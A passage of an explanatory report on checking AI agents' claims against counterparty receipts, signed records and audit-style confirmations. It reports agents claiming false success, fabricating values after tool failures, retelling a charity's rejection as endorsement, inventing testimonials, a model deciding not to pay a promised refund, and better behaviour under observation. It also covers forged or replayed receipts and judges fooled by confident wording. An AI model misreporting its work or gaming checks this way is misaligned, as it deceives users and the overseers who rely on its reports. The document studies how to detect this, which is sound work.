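# Counterparty confirmations and signed receipts as evidence of what AI agents did

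## Evidence from the other party to an action

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as send email, pay bills, book travel and change database records. When it finishes a task, it reports what it did in a closing message, summary or log. This report comes from the system whose conduct is in question. Most of these actions also involve another party, called the counterparty, such as the bank that carries out a payment, the mail server that accepts an email or the airline that changes a booking. The counterparty often keeps or issues a record, which can agree or conflict with the agent's account.

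The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and its software. The checker is whoever tests the agent's account of what it did, such as the agent's owner, an auditor or a monitoring program. Evidence from a counterparty reaches the checker as a receipt or a confirmation. A receipt is a record of one action or message, which somebody issues at the time. A confirmation is the counterparty's direct answer to a question from the checker.

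### One refund and the records around it

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to her card, while the airline's database has no record of it. Advani calls this false success: the agent claims to have completed an action, and the affected system shows otherwise. (In the customer-service tests that Advani analysed, it made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 3% on telecom tasks.)

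Suppose a checker wants to know whether the $686 was returned. Several records may exist outside the agent, including the response to the agent's tool call (a structured request to a program or an outside service).

| Record | Who writes it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the booking database | The airline, here also the operator | The airline's own books contain a refund | Whether money moved; the agent may be able to write the entry itself |
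| Response to the tool call | The payment processor | The processor accepted a request | Whether the refund failed later; the agent's software handles the response first |
| Entry in the processor's ledger | The payment processor | Amount, time and status of the refund | Whether the customer's bank credited the card |
| Credit on the card account | The customer's bank | The money arrived | Which agent, if any, asked for it |
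| Acceptance of the refund notice | The customer's mail server | A message reached the server | Everything about the money |

The credit on the card account is the record closest to what the customer cares about. It is also the one an outside checker is least likely to get, because a counterparty can withhold evidence and a bank has good reason not to discuss a customer's account with strangers.

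### Questions for every record

What any of these records is worth depends on the answers to the same few questions:

- Who issued the record?
- Is it intact?
- Did the issuer know the fact, and was the issuer independent of the agent and the operator?
- Which action, and which agent, does it refer to?
- Does it establish that a message arrived, that the counterparty accepted a request, or that the result took effect?
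- Did it reach the checker without passing through the agent?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Under its standard *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. These rules carry over if the agent and its operator take the company's place and the checker takes the auditor's. Knowledge and independence are separate requirements, and a source can easily meet only one. The customer's mail server is independent of the airline but has no information about the refund, while the airline's finance department may know all about the refund but works for the operator.

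A reliable record may not show who acted. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a teaching case in which a firm's mail gateway logs four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's own log contains three. Nobody disputes the gateway's record, but it doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth email outside its logged path, the agent's log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats identity as a foundation: each agent needs a link to a person or organisation that any counterparty can check. Without that link, the trail may lead to an agent that belongs to none of the participants. For the refund, a useful record would contain the order number, the amount, the time and a credential that only this agent uses.

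A request can also arrive without being accepted, or be accepted but never carried out. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), an international standard on evidence for settling disputes, lists separate services for origin, submission, transport, delivery, receipt and knowledge. All of these concern the passage of a message. Establishing whether the processor then moved the money requires a record from somebody who could observe the money.

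A recent addition to AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company receives from an outside source and then gives to its auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received and processed it, and must either test whether the company modified it or test the company's controls over it. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). A bank statement that an agent forwards to its owner raises the same concern, because the agent could have altered the file even though the bank is independent.

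*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services agents call should sign receipts, and it sets a stricter standard for the record. Neither the agent nor the operator should be able to forge it, even with full control of the software that runs the agent. The owner should be able to verify it alone, and to retrieve it later when the agent is unavailable or compromised. The record should come from a party that was present at the action and separate from the agent, and whoever stores it should not be able to read it. This last requirement protects privacy and has no bearing on whether the record is true. A customer's refund history is private, for example, and few businesses would publish receipts that anyone could read.

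### Hashes, signatures and shared keys

Cryptography mainly helps establish who issued a record and whether it has been altered. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string, the message digest. Changing one digit of an amount in the record changes the digest, so a checker who has the original digest from a trusted source can test any copy. The digest does not protect against a forger who replaces both it and the record, because anyone can compute a digest.

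A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the procedure. In the refund case, the processor would hash its record and use its private key to generate a signature from the digest. The checker would hash the copy it received with the same function, then run the verification algorithm with the processor's public key. If the agent had changed $68 to $686 along the way, verification would fail. Anyone can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create it. The signature therefore partly makes up for the receipt's indirect route, because the agent can't alter the receipt unnoticed, though it can still leave out receipts that don't fit its account.

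A message authentication code (MAC) lets a receiver authenticate a message using a secret key shared with the sender. The sender uses the key K and the message m to compute a tag t = MAC(K, m), and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the tags. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* page explains that the sender and the intended receivers must agree on K beforehand. According to one definition in NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* glossary entry, MACs protect authenticity and integrity but do not provide non-repudiation, meaning evidence that lets a third party attribute a message to its issuer even if the issuer denies it.

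For example, suppose the processor and the airline share K, and the processor sends the airline "refund of $686 accepted" with a tag. The airline recomputes the tag and finds a match. It knows it did not write the message, so the processor must have. But the tag can't prove this to the customer, because the airline could have written the same message and computed the same tag with its own copy of K. If the airline gives her K so that she can check the tag, she learns only that some holder of K made it, and there are now three holders. If the agent can also read K, it can produce any number of such "receipts".

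Non-repudiation provides evidence for resolving a dispute after someone denies a message, but it does not prevent the denial, according to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007). The glossary also separates a technical sense, in which a signature that verifies must have come from the matching private key, from a legal sense, in which somebody still has to establish who controlled that key. A receipt in the processor's name is therefore weak evidence if the operator has a copy of the processor's private key.

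When the airline signs its refund request, the processor gets proof of origin, but the airline gets proof of receipt only if the processor signs something in return. Shirey's account of the process, taken from an earlier author, puts the request for evidence before the action, so a checker who thinks of it a month later may have to ask for a confirmation instead.

A valid signature also stays valid, so a receipt can be replayed. An agent that received a genuine receipt for Monday's refund can present it again on Thursday as evidence of a refund it never made. The usual defence is a nonce, a random or non-repeating value that the parties include in the exchange so that the checker can reject old material. Matching order numbers against earlier receipts serves much the same purpose. Neither method helps against a dishonest issuer. Figuera notes that a service can re-sign an old event with its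 own key to produce a new receipt that passes verification.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a signed record proves only that the signer committed to its accuracy, not that the action happened. A processor will sign false receipts if its software is faulty or if it is colluding with the operator, and a checker cannot detect either from a single receipt. Figuera partly addresses this by comparing receipts from several services that should all have been involved.

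### What a receipt does to the odds

In an example with invented numbers, an agent claims 1,000 times to have made a refund, and 90% of the claims are true. The checker has a 95% chance of getting a receipt if the refund happened and a 1% chance if it did not.

| | Receipt | No receipt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund happened | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Refund did not happen | 1 | 99 | 100 |

A receipt raises the probability from 90% to about 99.9%, because 855 of the 856 cases with receipts are true. Without a receipt, the probability drops to about 31%, since 45 of those 144 cases are true.

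If the agent forges a receipt half the time when no refund took place, the bottom row changes from 1 and 99 to 50 and 50. A receipt now raises the probability only to 855/905, about 94%, and its absence lowers the probability only to 45/95, about 47%. A receipt is weaker evidence of a refund because the agent could have forged it, and a missing receipt is weaker evidence against one because an agent that made no refund would often have forged a receipt. Among claims that come with a receipt, the proportion that are false rises from 1 in 856 to about 1 in 18.

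The 1% has to cover most of the problems raised earlier, including forgery, replay, receipts that belong to another order, and errors by the issuer. It is lower when the agent cannot reach the signing key and higher when the receipts rely on a shared MAC key. Collecting more receipts of the same forgeable kind does not fix the problem. PCAOB auditors work under an equivalent rule that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. The example also assumes that the receipt is about the refund itself. If the receipt establishes only that the processor accepted a request, then 99.9% is the probability of acceptance, and the customer may not yet have received her money.

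### Missing and contradicting records

The probability fell to 31% because a receipt was so likely if the agent had told the truth. If the processor issued receipts for only 5% of refunds, and a receipt was still 95 times as likely after a real refund as after a false claim, a receipt would be just as convincing as before, but its absence would lower the probability only from 90% to about 89.5%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, derives the general result that, with that ratio held fixed, the update from missing evidence shrinks towards zero as the evidence becomes less likely to appear at all, so a missing record matters only where one was expected.

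Under Rule 803 of the US *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party may use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not occur, provided that the business regularly kept records of such matters. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. De Georgia* (1969), a witness testified that Hertz's computer system showed no later rental of a particular Mustang and that this indicated theft. Defence counsel objected that the evidence amounted to an assertion by the people who had entered the data, none of whom testified. The inference is still strong if a car-hire company records every rental, but it would be worthless if the company recorded them only occasionally.

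In 2026, agents' requests often produce no signed receipt because few services issue them. Figuera calls missing receipts an indirect signal of misbehaviour at best.

A contradicting record differs in kind from a missing one because it contains an entry that is incompatible with the agent's claim. The processor's ledger might list the $686 refund as declined, or as a refund of $68. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the processor records an explicit refusal in half of the cases where no refund happened, and by mistake in one in a thousand cases where one did. Such an entry lowers the probability that the refund happened from 90% to about 2%, much further than a missing record could.

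A missing record can amount to a contradiction when the register is complete. In Zhao's teaching case, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment in advance, and a separate server logs the approvals. The gateway shows that one email was delivered, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval for it. That gap contradicts the firm's claim to have followed the policy. A second email also has no approval on file, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao leaves the second email undecided because the approval may have been given and its record lost. Advani's missing refund is as damaging as a contradiction if every refund has to pass through the airline's database, since the database would then be a complete register.

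A claim about many actions is easier to refute than to support. One authenticated exception refutes "every refund the agent reported was paid", but supporting it requires evidence that covers every refund. A log written by the agent or its operator cannot provide that evidence, even if every entry is signed, because signatures cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over such a log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

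Even a contradicting record can be wrong. It may refer to a different order, or the issuer may have made a mistake. Timing also commonly causes errors, since a ledger entry marked "pending" on Tuesday does not refute a refund that reaches the card on Thursday. When two sources conflict, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do whatever further work will resolve the conflict, not automatically prefer the outside source. For the $686, that probably means going back to the processor with the order number.

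## Agents' accounts compared with outside records

Checkers rarely have a complete outside record to compare with an agent's account. Benchmarks are an exception, because researchers control the agent's database and can inspect it after every run. Advani analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which a language model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline, shop or telecom company and deals with a simulated customer. The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Results for the newer models released since then may differ.

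### Closing messages and the database

A run counts as a success if the database ends in the state the task called for. By that test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message, using two sets of text patterns. The first set picked out claims of completion, such as "successfully" or mention of a refund of a stated amount. The second picked out admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". A failed run counted as a false success if its message matched only the first set, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. Messages that matched both sets or neither counted as ambiguous.

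| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs, and most runs succeeded. False success occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail runs and in fewer than 0.5% of all telecom runs. A checker who has only a claim of success needs to know how often such claims are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of the claims were false in the airline tasks and 12% in the retail tasks. The refund example in the previous section assumed that 10% of such claims were false.

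Advani checked the labels by hand on 200 failed runs, and the human labels agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of them. The database test has a less visible problem because it covers the whole task. An agent that had to refund a fee and change a seat might make the refund and report it truthfully but not change the seat, and the run could still count as a false success. Some of the 616 false successes may therefore contain a true statement about one action.

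The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. A checker who reads that reasoning is still relying on the agent's own account. Advani found that in the false successes, the model wrote out reasons why the action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

Advani also analysed AppWorld, a benchmark of personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents there write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret a closing message to label the runs. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". The count leaves out two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

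### The low figure for telecom

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer can independently check the state of the system. The rate of false claims fell from nearly half of failures in the airline and retail tasks to 3% in the telecom tasks, as we would expect if independent checks reduce false claims.

Advani treats this as a hypothesis. Tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind, the 3% is based on 15 cases, and telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways. For example, they may give an agent more occasions to hand the customer over to a person. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The text patterns might fit refunds and cancellations better than repairs, and so miss some false claims about a phone line, but most of the missed claims would have landed in the ambiguous group. Even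 if every ambiguous telecom message were a false success, the total would be 21%, less than half the airline rate.

A better test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can see the result and once with a customer who cannot. It would also help to know whether the customer keeps false claims out of the closing message by correcting the agent during the conversation ("it still doesn't work"), or whether the agent makes fewer false claims because it expects someone to check. The first effect requires a counterparty who is talking to the agent, so only the second would help someone who checks the agent's account against a bank statement a week later.

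### Language models as judges

A common substitute for an outside record is a second language model, called a judge, which reads the transcript of a run and decides whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts. Each combination's score was the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the closing message, scored 0.64, and several scored below 0.5.

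Giving the judges more information did not help much. When Advani gave some judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63. Among failed runs, the judges did worse than guessing, with scores between 0.18 and 0.30. They usually rated an agent that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than an agent that claimed success. They rated runs with a confident closing message more favorably whether or not the action had happened.

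Advani trained much simpler classifiers on the words and word pairs in the transcripts, and they did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen before. A reviewer who reads the 10% of runs that the classifier ranks as most suspicious finds 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. However, half of the runs she reads are false alarms. The classifiers still learn how false claims tend to be worded, and neither they nor the judges check the database. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20–25% of the verdicts flipped with both methods.

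*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a judge. The AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding new staff and handling refunds, in two test environments that the institutes built separately. They wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, which the judge applied to the full record of tool calls. Human reviewers then read a 10% sample of the runs. In one run, an agent told a new employee by email that the staff handbook was attached. The judge marked the criterion as unmet because the tool call that sent the email had no attachment. The institutes report that the judge could generally identify such mismatches.

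These results are hard to reconcile fully, since Advani's judges could also read tool calls and did poorly even when given the task specification. Narrower questions may explain the difference. A judge can answer "Does this email have the handbook attached?" from the arguments of one tool call, but a confident closing message could sway its answer to "Did the agent complete the task?" However, Baek and colleagues did not measure how many false claims their judge missed, and Advani's judges included models as old as GPT-4o, so a newer judge might do better on the same runs.

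### Records that repeat the agent's account

An agent that wrongly claims success can also create records in other systems, which a checker may mistake for corroboration. In a flight-booking task described by Baek and colleagues, an agent clicked the button to pay. The browser tool's response included an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent didn't take one, but reported seeing a message that the payment had gone through. The tool output contains no such message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. After another click, again without taking a snapshot, the agent claimed to see the reservation details. It then created two entries in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was finished.

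A user who looked in the calendar would have found both flights. Google is independent of the agent and probably stored the entries correctly, but the agent typed them. The entries add no evidence beyond the agent's own statement, because the agent would have typed the same thing whether or not the booking existed. The user would have to ask the booking site whether there was a reservation.

A message the agent sends to someone else can be more useful, because the recipient has a copy the agent cannot change. In a refund task from the same evaluation, the agent's instructions forbade it to mention internal risk flags to the customer. It told the customer that the account had a "critical" risk level and was on a watchlist, then reported that it had revealed none of this. The customer's copy would be enough to refute that report. The new employee could likewise see that the handbook was missing,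 because in both cases the counterparty received what the agent's claim was about.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

Some false accounts begin with a failed tool call. The response to a tool call is often the first record a counterparty produces, and two 2026 studies suggest that the form of this response strongly affects whether the agent reports a failure honestly.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 test items in 16 fictional domains, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each item asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that the agent can get only from one tool. The test forces the agent to call the tool, which always returns something unusable, even on retries. The right answer is to report the failure. A second model, which could see the tool's response and description, classified the agents' answers.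 An answer counted as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's response could not support, or if it declined for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent privacy policy.

The main analysis used 688 items and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's response. Overall, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest, almost all of them because they presented an unsupported value. The rate varied enormously with what the tool returned:

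| Response from the tool | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, with the status "error" | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", required field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", unreadable value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by a redaction mark | 45.3% |

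When the tool reported the failure, the model reported it too. When the tool returned a useless value with the status "ok", the model had to detect the problem itself, and it answered dishonestly in about 19% of those cases on average. It did worst when something else appeared where the value should have been.

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction that the model begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. The instruction also listed the kinds of response that count as a failure. The dishonest share fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. With instructions that told the model to verify the response without requiring this line, the share was 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording. The line can also serve as a crude warning. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time, and when it left the line out, it fabricated a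 value in nearly half of the cases. The line is still a self-report, and because every response in the test was unusable, the test could not measure how often a model would write FAILED above a good value. The classifier also came from the same model family as the agent, and the human check of its labels covered only 30 answers.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks and a more realistic setting, with real files, databases and file permissions. Four agents worked on 30 tasks in which the researchers made one tool fail, for example by refusing access, timing out or returning a result with half of its rows missing. Every task had an alternative route to the right answer. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents gave the right answer in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%.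 The rate of wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Agents fabricated answers most often when the data was incomplete, doing so in 38.3% of those runs. In one, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of the rows it had received, when the correct total was $48,750. To separate the effect of a response's content from that of the type of fault, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

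An explicit signal roughly halved the problem in this study but eliminated it for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other. Grading probably explains part of the difference. Kaynar and colleagues compared the final answer with the truth, so they also counted an agent as fabricating if it took an alternative route and made an honest mistake. The model also matters. After an explicit denial, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated, whereas Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs, only slightly below its 37% with partial data.

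Agents that noticed a problem rarely fabricated an answer. Those that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times did so in only 7% of runs. When the data were partial or malformed, agents rarely repeated the call. Adding an instruction never to fabricate made no difference for incomplete data (the fabrication rate was 38% before and 40% after), presumably because the agents took the data to be complete. Written reasoning seems to have helped, unlike in Advani's reading of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

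They also added a second model as a monitor, supported by code that checked whether the figures in the agent's answer appeared in its tools' output or followed from the rows it had retrieved. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for incomplete data. The $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that the tool returned, so comparing it with the tool's output reveals no error. A checker would have to count the rows in the database.

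Most of this evidence concerns agents looking up information rather than making changes such as refunds, but the lesson for counterparties seems likely to carry over. If a payment service returns "ok" for a request it has not carried out, an agent may mistakenly report a refund that the customer has not received. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting such hidden failures into explicit errors before they reach the agent. This would require no change to the model, but they did not test it.

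### A rejection retold as an endorsement

Agents can also misreport a record that they received intact. The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky recounts in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents attempted to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a person. (Agents in the test by Baek and colleagues similarly guessed a new employee's address instead of looking it up.) A claim that the Claude agents had contacted 300 organisations would have been false, even though they did attempt the emails. A mail server usually returns a bounce message when it cannot deliver an email, so a checker with access to the mailbox could have separated many of the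 undelivered emails from those that people ignored.

One group of emails promoted a tool that Claude Opus 4.1 had made to check who is eligible for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both replies were explicit rejections. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". In later emails, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and that a senior director had tested it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had adopted it. Opus 4.1, which had correctly understood the rejection it received, eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

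Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, apparently with no sign that they conflicted. Among the non-Claude models, GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones.

Heifer's replies are close to the best evidence a counterparty can give, because the charity knew its own decision, had no stake in the agents' success, and gave the same answer through two representatives. But the replies were in the agents' mailboxes, where recipients of the later emails could not see them. In one of those emails, an agent writing to the charity GiveDirectly credited Heifer with a test of the tool's loading speed that another agent, o3, had run. Anyone at GiveDirectly who doubted this would have had to ask Heifer.

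That was possible only because the claim named Heifer. When the agents promoted a puzzle game, Opus 4.1 claimed that "many teachers" already used it in class, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 supplied testimonials from teachers it had made up. A checker has nobody to ask about a claim like that. By contrast, when o3 announced that it had won a vote to stay on as the group's leader, anyone could count the votes. It had not looked at them before announcing the result, and Sonnet 3.7 found that 9 of the 13 were against it.

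### A refund promised and not paid

In most of these cases it is unclear whether the agent knew that its account was false. The evidence is clearer in a case from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance when a customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar. The model promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it, and its reasoning records a decision not to pay.

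According to the business magazine Inc., the model decided to skip the refund because every dollar mattered, and it weighed the risk of a bad review or an escalation against the time a refund would take. Andon Labs listed "lying to customers about refunds" among the model's concerning behaviours. The promise to pay differs a little from false success because it does not claim that the payment has already happened. It becomes false as the days pass and no money arrives. A refund leaves an entry in a payment record, which Bonnie could look for.

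Bonnie was part of the simulation, and the instruction pushed the model towards profit, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents would do this to real customers. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also notes that a model can rationalise bad behaviour if it does not believe its actions affect real people. However, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions an earlier trial, not confined to simulation, in which the model also promised refunds that it never processed.

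In the Bonnie case, the model considered what the customer might do when no refund came. The later model, Claude Opus 4.8, seemed to decline unethical actions mainly to avoid bad consequences, sometimes including punishments that the simulation's designers might have built in. If models reason this way in real use, a customer who visibly checks her statement could deter false claims as well as expose them. Good behaviour under observation would then be weak evidence of how models treat customers who are unlikely to check.

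### Who noticed

Bonnie would have known whom to blame for the missing $3.50. In three incidents in 2026 the counterparty was in a worse position.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, which had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. Hugging Face, the counterparty, had noticed the intrusion first, but OpenAI linked it to the agents.

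In Australia, by contrast, the government learned from OpenAI that there had been access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Police in Philadelphia had a false tip. The message itself is normally the best evidence that somebody sent it, but Anthropic discovered that this one came from a test when it found the tip in its own test records.

A counterparty may therefore hold a record without knowing that an agent caused it, which limits what a checker can learn from a confirmation. If somebody had asked the Philadelphia police whether an AI agent had ever sent them a false tip, an honest officer might well have said no even though the tip was in their files. The police would have been much more likely to find the tip if the request had given its date and wording. But those details are in the operator's records, so the checker needs the operator's help to find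 evidence that is supposed to be independent of the operator. If an agent identified itself whenever it contacted an outside party, the checker would depend less on the operator, because the counterparty could search its own files for the agent's messages.

The Australian and Philadelphia cases came to light through the companies responsible for the systems. Their accounts are fairly credible, since a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing incident. But a checker cannot rely on every operator to search its logs and report what it finds. A lack of complaints from counterparties is also weak evidence that an agent has behaved well, because a counterparty that mistakes an agent's message for a person's has no reason to complain to the operator. For example, the police would probably have kept the tip on file with all the others if Anthropic had not searched its test records.

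## How auditors confirm balances with banks and customers

Financial auditors have long checked companies' claims by asking counterparties. A company tells its auditor how much money it has in the bank and how much its customers owe, and the auditor writes to the bank and some of the customers to ask whether the figures are correct. The American accounting profession made this compulsory for accounts receivable (the money customers owe) in 1939, after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins. The company's auditors had relied on other procedures and missed false inventories and receivables.

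The current American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and the United Kingdom use versions of the international standard, ISA 505.

### One confirmation from start to finish

Suppose a company's books show that a customer owes $20,000 on an invoice. The example comes from the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), in which the PCAOB explains its reasons for the standard. (The SEC is the US securities regulator, which approves the PCAOB's standards.)

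The auditor chooses which invoice to confirm, because the company could avoid any it had invented. The auditor then looks for a respondent who knows about the debt and has no strong reason to misstate it. A customer that depends on the company for most of its business might give a false answer under pressure. If the company's managers warn that a customer never answers confirmation letters, the auditor has to consider that they may not want the letter sent.

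The company usually supplies the customer's address as well, so some auditors compare it with the postal address or email domain on the customer's website. *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, tells auditors to test some or all of the addresses before sending confirmation requests.

The auditor must send the request and receive the answer directly, and not even the company's internal auditors may do either on the auditor's behalf. If the customer replies to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the customer to send the reply again. If the customer doesn't, the auditor counts it as no reply. An answer given only by telephone also counts as no reply. A written reply is suspect if it comes from a different address, does not identify the sender or shows no sign of answering the auditor's request. The explanation may be innocent, for example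 if the customer answers all such requests from one central mailbox, but the auditor has to check.

In the example, the customer answers that it owes $18,000. Auditors call a difference from the company's records an exception. The auditor investigates and finds that the customer had overpaid a different invoice by $2,000 and counted the excess towards this one, while the company had applied the money elsewhere, so neither set of books is wrong. To establish this, the auditor needs the customer's purchase orders and payments as well as the company's invoices, because the company could have written an invoice to explain away any difference.

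If a customer doesn't reply, the auditor follows up. If there is still no reply, the auditor turns to other evidence, such as later payments from the customer, shipping documents or a signed contract. Even a complete and accurate reply leaves some questions open, such as whether a customer that confirms it owes $20,000 intends to pay.

### Three ways to ask, and what silence means

In a positive request, the auditor asks for a reply in every case. The auditor usually states the balance and asks whether the respondent agrees. If nobody replies, the auditor has learned little and must do more work.

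A blank form is a positive request that leaves out the balance for the respondent to fill in, so they cannot simply sign it. Filling it in takes more effort, so fewer people reply, and the auditor has to find other evidence for more of the accounts. The auditor can infer even less from silence than with a pre-filled form, because the respondent cannot be reacting to a company figure they have never seen.

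A negative request states the balance and asks for a reply only if the respondent disagrees. No reply is meant to indicate agreement, but it could also mean the letter got lost, nobody opened it, or the respondent did not check the balance. AS 2310 therefore does not allow auditors to rely on negative requests alone. Auditors may use them to support other tests, for example when there are many small, similar balances and the auditor has good reason to expect few errors.

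ISA 505 is a little more permissive. The version published by the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, lets auditors use negative requests as the only detailed test of a balance if they meet every condition on a list. Ireland has since banned negative requests outright, according to CPA Ireland (2024). The United Kingdom has too, according to *ISA 505 External Confirmations*, a page from Circit, which sells confirmation software.

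ISA 505 also covers cases where only the counterparty can settle a point. If the auditor has decided that a reply is necessary and none arrives, other procedures cannot replace it, and the auditor must consider what this means for the audit opinion. The equivalent for a checker would be to leave the agent's claim unverified, however plausible the other records look.

### Cash, intermediaries and direct access

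When cash or receivables are significant in a company's accounts, AS 2310 requires the auditor to confirm them or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside party. The requirement for cash is new. For receivables, the auditor may fall back on documents the company received from outsiders if experience shows that confirmation won't work. Confirmation often fails because few customers of hospitals and utilities reply, and some large retailers and defence contractors refuse to answer as a matter of policy. Fear of phishing has also made people warier of replying, and many banks now tell customers to ignore unexpected letters about their accounts.

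Many banks answer auditors only through an intermediary, a service that passes requests and replies between them electronically. The auditor must find out what controls the service has against interception and alteration, and whether they work. The auditor must also find out whether the company being audited could override those controls, for instance because it owns a stake in the service. If it could, the auditor must not use the service.

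Direct access can replace a confirmation because the auditor sees the record that the bank's employee would have consulted. The auditor doesn't rely on the employee to copy the balance into a letter, reply, or check the record before signing. The PCAOB considers this evidence at least as persuasive as a confirmation. In the SEC notice's example, an auditor logs in to a bank's secure website with read-only access, using credentials that the bank provided. If the auditor instead watched a manager log in on the company's computer, the auditor would have to trust the manager's choice of website. A login with permission to change records would make the record less trustworthy. Direct access still depends on an honest source, so the auditor must consider the bank's incentives, as with a letter.

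These precautions improve the odds but do not guarantee a true answer, as the frauds at Parmalat, Peregrine and Wirecard showed.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

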